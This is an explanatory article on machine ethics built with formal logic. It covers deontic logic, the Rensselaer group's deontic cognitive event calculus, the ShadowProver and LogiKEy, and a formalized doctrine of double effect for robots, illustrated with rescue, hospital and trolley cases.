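# Formal logic for virtuous and self-sacrificing robots

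## What does it mean to build ethics into a machine by logic?

Machine ethics is the attempt to make machines themselves able to act ethically, as distinct from the ethics of the people who build or use them. In one branch, researchers write ethical principles as formulas in formal logic, and a program derives from them what a robot may, must or must not do. Much of this work comes from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where since the mid-2000s Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and their colleagues have built logical models of duty, harm done for a greater good, self-sacrifice and virtue.

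Suppose a rescue robot is searching a building after an earthquake. A beam is about to fall on two people, and the robot can save them only by putting its own body underneath. It does so, and the beam crushes the robot while the two people crawl out. The result is good, but the act is harder to judge because very different programs could have produced the same movement. A faulty map might have sent the robot under the beam by accident. The robot might follow a fixed routine of driving toward human voices, with nothing in its program about beams. Or the program might have derived that the beam would destroy the robot, that the two people would otherwise die, and that nobody else would be harmed. Before calling the act good, an observer would want to know which of these was the case, and what the robot would have done with a bystander in easy reach. If it would have shoved the bystander under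 the beam instead, nobody should want it in the building, even though it saved two people this time.

### Three families of ethical theory

How much the robot's reasoning matters in judging what it does depends on one's theory of ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) introduces the three main families of theory with one example, a person who obviously needs help. A utilitarian points out that helping will maximize well-being, a deontologist that a moral rule requires it, and a virtue ethicist that it would be charitable or benevolent. All three would help, but they disagree about harder cases.

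Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. In the classic version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* attributes to Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, an act is right if and only if it yields a greater total of good minus bad than any other act open to the agent. On this view the accidental rescue under the beam was as right as the reasoned one. The theory looks convenient for a computer, since it turns a moral decision into prediction and addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates a notorious problem with a case called Transplant, in which a surgeon can kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five. If the choice has no other effects, killing the patient yields the better total, as does shoving one bystander under the beam to save two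 people.

Deontologists judge a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm, and in the most familiar versions of deontology, some choices are forbidden however good their effects. Many deontologists hold that an act's wrongness depends on what the agent intends, either as an end or as a means. This idea underlies the doctrine of double effect, which *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalizes in logic. A later section discusses that work. Deontology also allows for supererogatory acts, which are morally good but go beyond what duty requires. A human rescuer who chose to die under the beam would be an example. Strict consequentialism has no such category, because it makes dying a duty whenever dying leads to the best total outcome.

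Virtue ethicists start from character. They define a virtue as a deep-seated disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in certain ways for certain reasons. Someone who deals honestly only out of fear of getting caught is not an honest person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is therefore reckless to credit anyone with a virtue because of one act, or even a series of similar acts, without knowing the reasons behind them. A virtue ethicist would learn very little about the robot from a single rescue. Full virtue also takes practical wisdom, which includes the ability to see which features of a situation matter most, and people generally acquire that only through experience.

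### How much of the ethics is in the machine

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor classifies machines independently of these theories. The actions of ethical impact agents merely have ethical consequences, as when a digital watch helps its owner get to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety. Examples are a device that warns a pilot of another plane on a collision path and a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about many situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. They act from ethical principles rather than merely in accordance with them, as implicit agents do. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and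 free will.

The robot that always drives toward voices is an implicit agent at best. The one that derived what the beam would do, and whom it would spare, is a candidate for an explicit agent, the kind Moor recommends as the target for research. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that anything short of a full ethical agent is not an agent at all. If that is right, the robot under the beam did nothing that deserves praise, but its designers would still have to decide how it should select its movements.

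Moor's definition of an explicit agent doesn't specify how the machine acquires its ethics. Programmers might write it by hand, or a neural network might learn it in training. But Moor suggests assessing the result by asking the machine to justify its decisions and comparing its justifications with those of good human judges. A formal proof is an unusually strict kind of justification.

### What a deontic logic adds

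A formal logic has an alphabet of symbols, a grammar that determines which strings of symbols are formulas, and rules of inference for deriving new formulas from old ones. The best-known rule, modus ponens, derives q from p and "if p then q" (p → q). A proof is a list of formulas, each of which is a premise, is an axiom, or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. The rules depend only on the shape of the formulas, so a computer can apply them and another can check the proof. The logic's semantics, which is separate from these rules, determines when a formula is true.

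Deontic logic adds symbols for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. One new operator is enough to begin with. Read O(p) as "it ought to be the case that p", and ¬p as "not p". Then p is forbidden when O(¬p) holds, and permissible when O(¬p) does not. The benchmark system, standard deontic logic, adds three principles to ordinary propositional logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets them out:

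- O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If a conditional ought to hold, and its first part ought to hold, then so ought its second part.
- O(p) → ¬O(¬p). Obligations never conflict.
- If p is provable with no premises, then so is O(p).

That is enough for a small proof about the beam. Let h stand for "the robot shoves a bystander under the beam" and s for "the two people live", and write ∧ for "and". The robot's overseers supply one premise, that h is forbidden. Is h still forbidden when the two people live?

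1. O(¬h). This is the premise.
2. (h ∧ s) → h. This is a truth of ordinary logic: if both hold, the first holds.
3. ¬h → ¬(h ∧ s). This is line 2 turned around.
4. O(¬h → ¬(h ∧ s)). Line 3 needed no premises, so the last of the three principles applies.
5. O(¬h) → O(¬(h ∧ s)). This follows from line 4 by the first principle.
6. O(¬(h ∧ s)). This follows from lines 1 and 5 by modus ponens.

So shoving the bystander is forbidden even in combination with the survival of the two. The proof doesn't depend on what s is, so the result would be the same with twenty survivors. These six lines give the deontologist's answer to Transplant. But someone had to choose the premise in line 1, because the logic did not supply it, and a different premise would have produced a robot with different ethics.

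The system is also not expressive enough for most real uses. It has no symbols for agents or for what they do, believe or intend, so it cannot distinguish harm a robot intends from harm it merely foresees. The Rensselaer group later built a much more expressive logic that can represent these things, the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC).

### The 2006 proposal

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) is the founding statement of the Rensselaer program. Its thesis is that a robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible in a deontic logic that humans have chosen. The robot should also perform every relevant obligatory action, subject to ties and conflicts, because otherwise it could satisfy the thesis by never moving.

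To build ethics into a machine by logic, humans first pick an ethical code. It may be utilitarian, Kantian, religious or a blend, and Bringsjord and colleagues express no preference. Logicians translate the code into formulas, then add general truths about time, events and actions, and particular facts about the workplace, such as the floor plan of a hospital. A theorem prover reasons from all of these. When it can't settle a case either way, the robot suspends its action and people take over, using software that lets them query the prover and reason about its results. The proofs must be in a style that humans can follow, since the overseers are supposed to understand why the robot may act. This default is cautious, but if the prover stalls while the beam is falling, waiting for the overseers amounts to letting the two people die.

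Their worked example has two robots on night duty in an intensive care unit. One could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. The other could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. The example has four candidate codes, ranging from a harsh utilitarian one to one that requires both robots to look after their patients, and it ranks the four possible outcomes from best to worst. The prover checks whether the best outcome follows from each code, and finds that it follows only from the code that requires both robots to provide care. The group had a working implementation of this. However, the ranking of outcomes and the assumption that the robots carry out their strictest obligations were both inputs, so the prover showed only that good conduct follows from a good code if the robots obey it.

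One reason Bringsjord and colleagues give for using logic is that ethicists already state theories and dilemmas in sentences and reason over them. Another is logic's record in computer science, a field that grew out of it. Their most important reason is trust, because they see only two ways to establish that software deserves it. One can run the software on test cases and observe that it does well, or prove that it will behave as expected. Testing is inductive, so software can pass every trial and still fail on the next case. A valid proof guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true, but a robot's premises about where the beam and the people are come from its sensors, which can be wrong.

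They also name three problems of their own. The most interesting is that people break their obligations, and standard deontic logic copes badly with the aftermath. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm found the difficulty in 1963. In their hospital version:

1. Jones ought to perform lifesaving surgery: O(s).
2. It ought to be that if Jones performs it, he tells the patient so: O(s → t).
3. If Jones does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will: ¬s → O(¬t).
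4. Jones does not perform it: ¬s.

This is an ordinary situation that could happen in any hospital. Yet lines 1 and 2 yield O(t), lines 3 and 4 yield O(¬t), and the system rules out conflicting obligations. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so one lapse by a human colleague could let the robot prove that any action is permissible. Logics that avoid the paradox exist, and in 2006 the group was adapting some of them.

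The other two problems are speed and scope. The more a logic can express, the slower the search for proofs. The method also can't be used where nobody can state an ethical code. Bringsjord and colleagues accept this limit and advise against putting robots into life-or-death situations for which experts cannot express the governing principles in plain language.

### Proof or training

The obvious alternative to logic is to let the machine learn good conduct from examples, as people largely do. The best argument for this is that people can often recognize decent behavior without being able to state the rule behind it, and a learner needs only the recognized cases, not the rule. Virtue ethicists would add that applying rules takes judgment, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many deontologists now agree. Moor thought that machines' lack of everyday knowledge was probably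 the most serious objection to ethical robots. Language models have since learned a great deal of that knowledge from examples rather than hand-written axioms, which counts in favor of learning.

In Rensselaer's account of a project for the US Office of Naval Research, Bringsjord grants that no set of rules written in advance can cover every situation in war. His remedy is more reasoning rather than training. The robot would run a very fast ethical check on every decision and use slower, deeper logic when needed. The example in the account is a robot medic that must decide whether to cause a wounded Marine intense pain to stop a possibly fatal bleed.

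A trained machine comes with no guarantee of how it will act, and usually with no reason for its actions that a person can read. It could carry out a thousand good rescues and still have a policy that shoves bystanders under beams in the next one. The proof about h and s covers that case in advance, and an overseer can read it line by line.

Tests catch faults that would be missed by a proof that each separate action is permissible. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2025) describes a small robot with a hard-wired rule against letting humans come to harm. Every half second it simulates about thirty possible next actions and favors the least dangerous. When another robot stood in for a person about to fall into a hole, it intercepted that robot in every run. With two such stand-ins in danger, it often dithered, and in one run it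 lost both although it could easily have reached one of them. Winfield attributes the dithering to the robot's ability to change its choice every half second.

Some researchers now want to combine the two approaches. Elizaveta Tennant of University College London argued in January 2026 that learning alone is not enough, since a system may mimic good behavior without understanding what is at stake. Tennant proposed joining reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to formal constraints that people can verify. The talk was part of a machine ethics workshop in Singapore, at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues report in *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop* that they accepted 11 of 23 submissions. Three of the workshop's organizers, Louise Dennis and Raynaldio Limarga of Manchester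 and Marija Slavkovik of Bergen, also co-chair a series on Formal Ethical Agents and Robots. ART-AI's *FEAR 2026* announced the series' third meeting for 3 November 2026 in Manchester, on logics for morality and on how to specify and verify ethical reasoning. In mid-2025 Winfield described the field as basic research by a very small community and knew of no ethical robot in real-world use.

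## How can beliefs, intentions and duties be written so that a program can reason with them?

The Rensselaer group built the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) to represent what a robot believes, intends and ought to do. DCEC combines the event calculus, an existing logic of actions and time, with modal operators. A modal operator turns a whole statement, such as "the beam is falling", into a new one, such as "the robot believes at time 3 that the beam is falling".

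### Events and what they change

The event calculus is a set of axioms in first-order logic, the standard logic of objects, their properties and the quantifiers "all" and "some". It describes the world through fluents, which are facts that can change over time. Suppose the rescue robot wedges a jack under a sagging beam at time 2, and an aftershock knocks the jack away at time 5. "The beam is supported" is then a fluent, and four formulas describe the episode:

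- happens(wedge, 2)
- initiates(wedge, supported, 2)
- happens(aftershock, 5)
- terminates(aftershock, supported, 5)

A general axiom connects events to the facts they start:

happens(e, t₁) ∧ initiates(e, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬clipped(t₁, f, t₂) → holds(f, t₂)

Here clipped(t₁, f, t₂) means that some event between the two times terminates the fluent f. Nothing happens between times 2 and 4, so holds(supported, 4) follows. The derivation fails for time 6 because the aftershock comes in between, and a companion axiom gives ¬holds(supported, 6).

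However, the four formulas don't rule out other events between times 2 and 4, so the reasoner assumes that only the recorded events happened. Learning of an earlier aftershock at time 3 would overturn its conclusion. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because an extra premise can remove a conclusion, which could not happen with the six-line proof about shoving a bystander.

### The killer and the knife

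The obvious way to add belief or knowledge would be as one more predicate, on a par with "happens". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show with a small murder case why this fails. Let a be a detective and K stand for "knows":

1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))). The detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer.
2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)). The detective does not know that Moe is the killer.
3. Moe = owner(knife). Moe does in fact own the knife.
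4. K(a, Killer(Moe)). This follows from lines 1 and 3, because first-order logic allows anyone to replace a name by another name of the same thing.
5. Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other.

The three premises could easily all be true, so the fault lies in line 4. First-order logic is extensional, which means that only what a name refers to matters, not the name itself. Knowledge is intensional (not "intentional"). The detective can know something about the owner of the knife without knowing it about Moe, even if Moe is the owner. As with Jones the surgeon, one such contradiction would let a robot prove any action permissible.

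Making belief a fluent of the event calculus, belief(a, f), fails under the same substitution, according to the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab's *the deontic cognitive event calculus dcec*. The lab adds that more elaborate encodings in first-order logic "all seem to fail".

DCEC treats K as an operator and bans substitution inside it, with a sensible exception. If the detective also knows that Moe owns the knife, the conclusion about Moe follows within the detective's knowledge, because both facts are already there.

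### Sorts and operators

DCEC is a sorted logic, so every term has a type, as variables do in many programming languages. The main sorts are agents, moments, events, fluents, action types and actions. An action type, such as lifting, is abstract. Combining it with an agent gives an action, such as the robot's lifting. Actions count as events, so the axioms about events apply to whatever the robot does.

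The operators are these, with a for an agent, t for a time and φ for any formula:

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| P(a, t, φ) | a perceives at t that φ |
| K(a, t, φ) | a knows at t that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | a believes at t that φ |
| D(a, t, φ) | a desires at t that φ |
| I(a, t, φ) | a intends at t that φ |
| S(a, b, t, φ) | a tells b at t that φ |
| C(t, φ) | it is common knowledge at t that φ |
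| O(a, t, φ, χ) | at t, if φ holds, a ought to bring about χ |

Operators can nest, so one can write that John believes that Mary perceived rain. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017) describes Spectra, a planner that accepts such formulas as goals. Spectra could look for a sequence of actions after which Jack believes that Jill believes there is one block on the table.

The obligation operator takes four arguments: an agent, a time, a condition, and an action that the agent ought to do or refrain from. The official grammar restricts the fourth argument, χ, to an action happening or not happening, but in its own trolley simulation the group uses an outcome instead, that two people never die.

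The separate condition resolves the paradox about Jones, who fails to operate. In DCEC the duty to tell the patient and the duty not to tell have different conditions, and no rule combines "he ought to operate" with "if he operates, he ought to tell" into an unconditional duty to tell. The drawback is that obligations no longer extend to their logical consequences. The six-line proof depended on that extension, so it has no direct counterpart in DCEC.

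### From a duty to an intention

Two inference rules do most of the work in the ethical models. The first carries beliefs forward in time:

- From B(a, t₁, Γ), where Γ is a set of formulas that proves φ, and t₁ ≤ t₂, infer B(a, t₂, φ).

In words, whatever follows from an agent's beliefs is also one of its beliefs, then and at every later time. The second rule turns duty into intention:

- From B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)) and O(a, t, φ, χ), infer K(a, t, I(a, t, χ)).

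If an agent has a duty to act under a certain condition, and believes both that it has this duty and that the condition holds, then it knows that it intends to act. DCEC also has rules that an agent knows whatever it perceives, believes whatever it knows, and knows only what is true.

Now let r be the rescue robot, p the statement that Ann is trapped at time 1, and L the statement that the robot lifts the beam at time 3. (The published rules mark the agent inside the action with a star, to show that it thinks of the action as its own. This is a case of de se belief, which a later section explains.)

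1. P(r, 1, p). The robot sees that Ann is trapped.
2. O(r, 2, p, L). If she is trapped, it ought to lift the beam.
3. B(r, 2, O(r, 2, p, L)). It believes that it has this duty.
4. K(r, 1, p). From line 1, since perceiving implies knowing.
5. B(r, 1, p). From line 4, since knowing implies believing.
6. B(r, 2, p). From line 5, by carrying the belief forward.
7. K(r, 2, I(r, 2, L)). From lines 6, 3 and 2, by the rule about duty.
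8. I(r, 2, L). From line 7, since what is known is true.

Line 2 is needed as well as line 3 because, without it, a robot that somebody had tricked into believing it had a duty to burn the building down would intend to do so. In practice line 2 gives little protection, because the same programmers usually supply both lines. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) drops the third premise in a simplified fragment of DCEC, where a merely believed duty is enough to give the agent a goal.

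The rules assume a very capable agent. One rule lets the reasoner infer from an intended action that the agent perceives itself doing it. Since perceiving something implies knowing it, and knowing it implies that it is true, the reasoner can conclude that every intended action takes place. A robot that intended to lift the beam could therefore prove that it had done so, even if its arm was jammed. Mistaken beliefs are also permanent. If the robot mistook a coat for Ann, it would go on believing that she was trapped at time 1, whatever it learned later.

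DCEC makes the idealizing assumption that agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic believes every theorem. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord discuss this assumption themselves, conceding that people aren't like this and saying that the rule better suits organizations and other deliberate, strategic actors. The rule matters for blame, because if it follows from the robot's beliefs that lifting the beam will crush somebody else, the robot counts as having believed it would, even if its program never derived it.

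Two duties can also conflict. RAIR Lab built a simulation in which a robot must give health packs to injured soldiers but finds two soldiers and only one pack. The duty rule would produce two intentions, and the robot can carry out only one. The robot uses DCEC to recognize the dilemma, then looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack. If it finds none, it forces itself to choose. This is better than the dithering of Winfield's robot, but the search for a solution is an addition to the inference rules.

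### Meaning without possible worlds

Most logicians would ask what B means, beyond the rules for using it. The usual answer uses models, which are mathematical descriptions of ways things could be. *Proof-Theoretic versus Model-Theoretic Consequence* (Schroeder-Heister, 2008) explains the standard view that a sentence follows from premises if and only if every model of the premises is also a model of the sentence. For knowledge and belief, the models usually contain many possible worlds. The detective knows that the knife's owner is the killer if this is true in every world compatible with what the detective knows. In some of those worlds somebody other than Moe owns the knife, so it does not follow that the detective knows Moe is the killer.

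Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explicitly reject possible worlds for DCEC and use proof-theoretic semantics, in which the rules of inference give the symbols their meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof-Theoretic Semantics* traces the idea to Gerhard Gentzen's remark that the rules for introducing a logical symbol define it, and that the rules for eliminating it are consequences of the definition. For example, one may infer p ∧ q from p and q together, and a person who has grasped this rule knows what ∧ means. The rule that p may be inferred from p ∧ q follows from that meaning. In the same way, the meaning of B in DCEC is given by the rules for inferring statements that contain it and for drawing conclusions from them.

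This makes DCEC easy to extend. Anyone who needs a new operator can supply rules for it without working out what it means across worlds, and the group later added one for character traits. But badly chosen rules can allow a proof of any statement from any other, as the philosopher Arthur Prior showed in 1960 with an invented connective, "tonk". Its rules let a reasoner infer "p tonk q" from p, and q from "p tonk q". A logician can use models to catch such a connective, by showing that its rules lead from truth to falsehood. Without models, somebody has to find another way to show that a growing list of rules is consistent.

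### How ShadowProver searches for a proof

ShadowProver is the group's automated theorem prover for DCEC. The group wanted to reuse one of the good provers that already existed for first-order logic. Treating the operators as ordinary predicates would be the fastest way to do so, but it brings back the contradiction about the knife. Describing all of DCEC's rules inside first-order logic and reasoning about them there is accurate but can be extremely slow.

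ShadowProver instead hides the modal formulas from the first-order prover. Govindarajulu and colleagues give the procedure in pseudocode, and RAIR Lab's *ShadowProver* has a shorter version. It is a loop:

1. Replace every modal formula, in the premises and in the goal, by a new symbol with no internal structure. This is the formula's shadow, and the same formula always gets the same shadow.
2. Give the result, which is now a plain first-order problem, to an ordinary prover called SNARK. If SNARK finds a proof, stop.
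3. If it doesn't, go back to the original formulas and add whatever the modal rules yield, including what follows inside each agent's beliefs. If this adds nothing new, report failure. Otherwise return to step 1.

Suppose that John believes he is happy and believes he is smiling, and the goal is to prove that John believes he is happy and smiling. In the first round, the prover replaces the premises with the symbols s₁ and s₂ and the goal with s₃. SNARK can't prove s₃ from s₁ and s₂ because the three symbols are unrelated. The prover then derives "happy and smiling" from "happy" and "smiling" within John's beliefs, and adds the corresponding belief to the premises. In the second round, the shadow of this new premise is s₃, the same as the goal's, so the proof succeeds.

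In the murder case, "the detective knows that the knife's owner is the killer" becomes s₁. Even if SNARK has the fact that Moe is the owner, s₁ contains no name to replace, so SNARK never derives line 4.

The algorithm also seems to miss some valid inferences for the same reason, at least in the published sketch. If the detective believes of each suspect that he is lying, then the detective believes that Moe is lying. But the general statement and the one about Moe have different shadows, so SNARK can't connect them, and the sketch has no modal rule that would. Govindarajulu and colleagues leave for future work the proofs that their algorithm is sound (it proves only what follows from the rules) and complete (it proves everything that follows). They also report no benchmark against other provers, because no similar system for DCEC existed.

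The larger difficulty is undecidability, which no better algorithm can remove. Alonzo Church proved that no procedure can determine, for every first-order formula, whether it is provable. A systematic search will eventually find any first-order proof that exists, but if there is none, it may run forever. Some newer versions of DCEC, which also allow statements about properties of properties, lack even the guarantee that an existing proof will be found. In the 2024 paper *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, the group handles this by having the system stop the prover if it takes too long. None of the paper's three case studies came near the time limit. In the trolley simulations of 2017, which had fewer than forty background formulas, ShadowProver needed only about a second for its share of the checking.

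A prover's timeout is dangerous when the lack of a proof counts in the robot's favor. In the group's version of double effect, an agent passes the test of not intending a harm if no such intention can be derived. A program that treated "no proof found in time" as "no proof exists" could pass a robot that did intend the harm, merely because the prover was slow.

The group has built other provers. RAIR Lab's *TALOS* describes a prover of that name as fast on most problems, but with proof output that is "bare bones at best". That is a serious drawback if human overseers are supposed to read the proofs. *Eminence Prover*, which draws on several existing provers, is a project for DCEC and its later version that handles uncertainty. ShadowProver is dated, since RAIR Lab's instructions call for Java 8 and warn that the prover may not work on newer versions.

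### Degrees of belief

In DCEC as described so far, an agent either believes something or doesn't, and whatever it perceives is true. But a robot with a dusty camera may misperceive things, so it needs weaker grades of belief. *Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) proposes five grades, adapted from Roderick Chisholm, the philosopher who also found the paradox about Jones. From weakest to strongest, a statement can be acceptable, have some presumption in its favor, be beyond reasonable doubt, be evident, or be certain. The definitions compare how reasonable different attitudes toward a statement are. For instance, a statement is beyond reasonable doubt if believing it is more reasonable than withholding judgment.

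To make "more reasonable" computable, they compare the probabilities of two statements if both have them. If either lacks a probability but both are provable, the statement with the lower-cost proof counts as more reasonable. Otherwise, it is the statement that would need the smaller change to the agent's background knowledge. They called the system a work in progress and left the cost of a proof and the size of a change to be defined later.

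In *Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents*, Giancola (2023) developed the idea into a full logic, the inductive deontic cognitive event calculus (IDCEC), with its own reasoner, ShadowAdjudicator. In one example, a driver's light has just turned green while another car accelerates toward the crossing. The driver can conclude, without computing a probability, that the other car will very likely run its red light, and can therefore wait.

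In the 2024 paper, the scale of belief strength has eleven values, from 5 (certain) through 0 (counterbalanced) to −5 (certainly not). Perception gives a belief of strength 4, rather than 5 as in 2017, because what one sees may be an illusion. Being told something gives a belief of only strength 1. A belief persists over time only if the premises don't rule it out, so the robot that mistook a coat for Ann could now give up that belief.

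In one case study, three scouting machines report to a fourth agent, which must judge whether two men in a building are working on a bomb. The first flyover shows nothing, and a dust storm blinds the second drone, so the judge's belief in a threat stays at 0. Radar through the wall then detects the men around a device, and the belief rises to 1, "more likely than not". When the dust clears, the drone sees a car engine, and the judge concludes that a threat is unlikely.

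In both systems a conclusion is as strong as its weakest premise. This rule is easy for people to follow, but it ignores how uncertainty accumulates across premises. Ten independent premises that are each 95% probable have only about a 60% chance of all being true, yet under this rule ten "overwhelmingly likely" beliefs still yield an "overwhelmingly likely" conclusion. A robot that applied the rule to a long chain of sensor readings would be overconfident.

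### Borrowing a prover

Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, take nearly the opposite route with LogiKEy, a framework for building and testing ethical and legal theories. Instead of writing a prover for one rich logic, they translate many deontic logics into higher-order logic, for which powerful general provers such as Isabelle/HOL and Leo-III already exist. Higher-order logic allows statements about functions and properties as well as objects, and this is enough to define possible worlds inside it. A proposition becomes a function that returns true or false for each world. "Possibly φ" then becomes

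λw. ∃v (R(w, v) ∧ φ(v))

which is the function that returns true for a world w if φ is true in some world v accessible from w. The prover needs no special rules for "possibly", because it can simply unfold the definition.

One of the logics they embed, Lennart Åqvist's system E, ranks worlds from better to worse. "ψ is obligatory, given φ" is true if ψ holds in all the best of the worlds where φ holds. For Jones, the best worlds are those where he operates and tells the patient. Among the worlds where he doesn't operate, the best are those where he doesn't tell the patient. So he ought to operate and tell, but given that he won't operate, he ought not to tell, and these two duties don't contradict each other.

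The main advantage of this approach over DCEC is its guarantees. Benzmüller and colleagues report that the embedding of system E is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the embedding exactly when it is valid in system E. Isabelle also includes model finders, which search for a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false, so a user can often learn why a proof failed instead of waiting for a timeout. Higher-order logic is also undecidable, but Benzmüller and colleagues argue that problems decidable before the translation remain decidable afterward. They tested the framework on data protection law and on Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency, a demanding ethical theory.

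Using possible worlds does not automatically solve the problem in the knife example. If a user writes "the owner of the knife" as a fixed name for Moe, higher-order logic still allows one to be substituted for the other inside "knows", just as first-order logic did. To prevent this, the user has to let the owner vary from world to world.

In 2019, LogiKEy mainly covered logics of obligation. It has since expanded, and *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) cites a LogiKEy embedding of public announcement logic, which describes how agents' knowledge changes when somebody makes a public statement. LogiKEy is the better tool for showing that an ethical code is free of contradictions, since a model finder may be able to produce a situation in which all the code's rules hold at once. But to write the doctrine of double effect in LogiKEy, somebody would first have to combine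 time, events, belief, intention and obligation in one embedding, while DCEC already has all five.

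## When may a machine do harm for the sake of a greater good?

Under the doctrine of double effect (DDE), an act with a bad effect may be permissible if the agent neither intends the harm nor uses it as a means to the good, and the good sufficiently outweighs the harm. In 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote the doctrine as a set of formal conditions in DCEC and tried them on two versions of the trolley problem.

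### From self-defense to bombing raids

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century discussion of self-defense. Augustine had held that killing an attacker to save oneself is wrong because it comes from excessive self-love. Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. Someone who fights off an attacker may intend only to stay alive, even if the attacker dies. But he considered it unlawful to use more force than the defense requires.

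Later Catholic writers turned this into a list of conditions. In Joseph Mangan's 1949 version, the act must be good or at least indifferent in itself, the agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one, the bad effect must not produce the good one, and there must be a proportionately grave reason for permitting the harm. In traditional Catholic applications, the ban on killing an innocent person as a means is absolute. Some secular versions are weaker and require only that a harm used as a means have more justification than the same harm as a side effect. Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that agents must also accept some risk or loss themselves to keep the harm small.

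The standard illustration of the doctrine of double effect (DDE) is a pair of bombing raids. A tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will. Even if the same number of people die, DDE can permit only the first raid, whereas a program that merely adds up consequences would treat the two alike.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give two reasons for building the doctrine of double effect into machines. Experiments suggest that ordinary people use it to make moral judgments, whatever ethical theory they favor, and many legal systems rely on it. If people expect a robot to justify a harmful act, it seems sensible for the robot to reason in a way they already accept.

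### The conditions in words

The model needs two inputs. One is a ranking of actions from forbidden through neutral to obligatory, and the other is a utility function, which assigns a number to each effect. An action then complies with DDE if it meets all of these conditions:

- **C1.** The action is not forbidden.
- **C2.** Its net utility is greater than some positive threshold γ.
- **C3a.** Every effect that the agent intends is a good one.
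- **C3b.** The agent intends none of the harm.
- **C4.** The agent does not use the bad effects as a means to the good ones.
- **C5.** If there are bad effects, the agent would rather the situation were different and it did not have to act.

C1 comes from deontology and C2 from consequentialism, so a robot that follows DDE needs elements of both. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord know of no earlier rigorous treatment that discussed C5. They include it because people normally invoke double effect in situations they would rather not be in, but they leave it out of their formal version because it concerns what the agent would do if circumstances were different.

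Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) took up that problem in a separate paper, *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, which splits C5 into a desire that the situation be different and a belief that in a different situation the agent would not perform the action. To prove "if φ were true, ψ would be true", the reasoner may drop some of its background formulas, provided that the rest are consistent with φ, and then add φ and try to derive ψ. But the rule allows any consistent selection. Suppose the reasoner knows that Ann is in Paris and Bob is in London. It can prove that if they were in the same city, Bob would be in Paris, by dropping the fact about Bob, and also that Ann would be in London, by dropping the fact about Ann. A robot with enough background knowledge might similarly be able to prove its own reluctance by dropping the right formulas.

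### The conditions in symbols

Let a be the agent, α the type of action, t the time and σ the situation. Γ is the set of formulas describing the system's knowledge of the world. Γ ⊢ φ means that Γ proves φ, and Γ ⊬ φ means that it does not. α_I is the set of fluents that the action initiates, α_T is the set that it terminates, and μ(f, y) is the utility of fluent f at time y. H is the horizon, the last moment the check covers. In the formulas below, b is a fluent with negative utility and g is one with positive utility.

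- **F1.** Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)). Nothing in Γ proves that the agent ought to refrain.
- **F2.** Γ ⊢ Σ_y [Σ μ(f, y) for f in α_I − Σ μ(f, y) for f in α_T] > γ, with y running from t + 1 to H. The utility of everything the action starts, minus the utility of everything it ends, exceeds the threshold.
- **F3a.** Γ ⊢ I(a, t, holds(g, y)) for some g in α_I, or Γ ⊢ I(a, t, ¬holds(b, y)) for some b in α_T. The agent intends to start something good or to end something bad.
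- **F3b.** Γ ⊬ I(a, t, holds(b, y)) for every b in α_I, and Γ ⊬ I(a, t, ¬holds(g, y)) for every g in α_T. There is no proof that the agent intends any of the harm.
- **F4.** Γ ⊢ ¬▷(holds(b, t₁), holds(g, t₂)) for every bad effect b and good effect g. The symbol ▷ stands for "is a means to". Three similar formulas cover effects that consist in a fluent's no longer holding.

F3a is weaker than C3a because it requires only one intended good effect. But Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add that F2 must still hold after the reasoner removes all the other good effects. An agent therefore can't justify a harm by a benefit it didn't intend.

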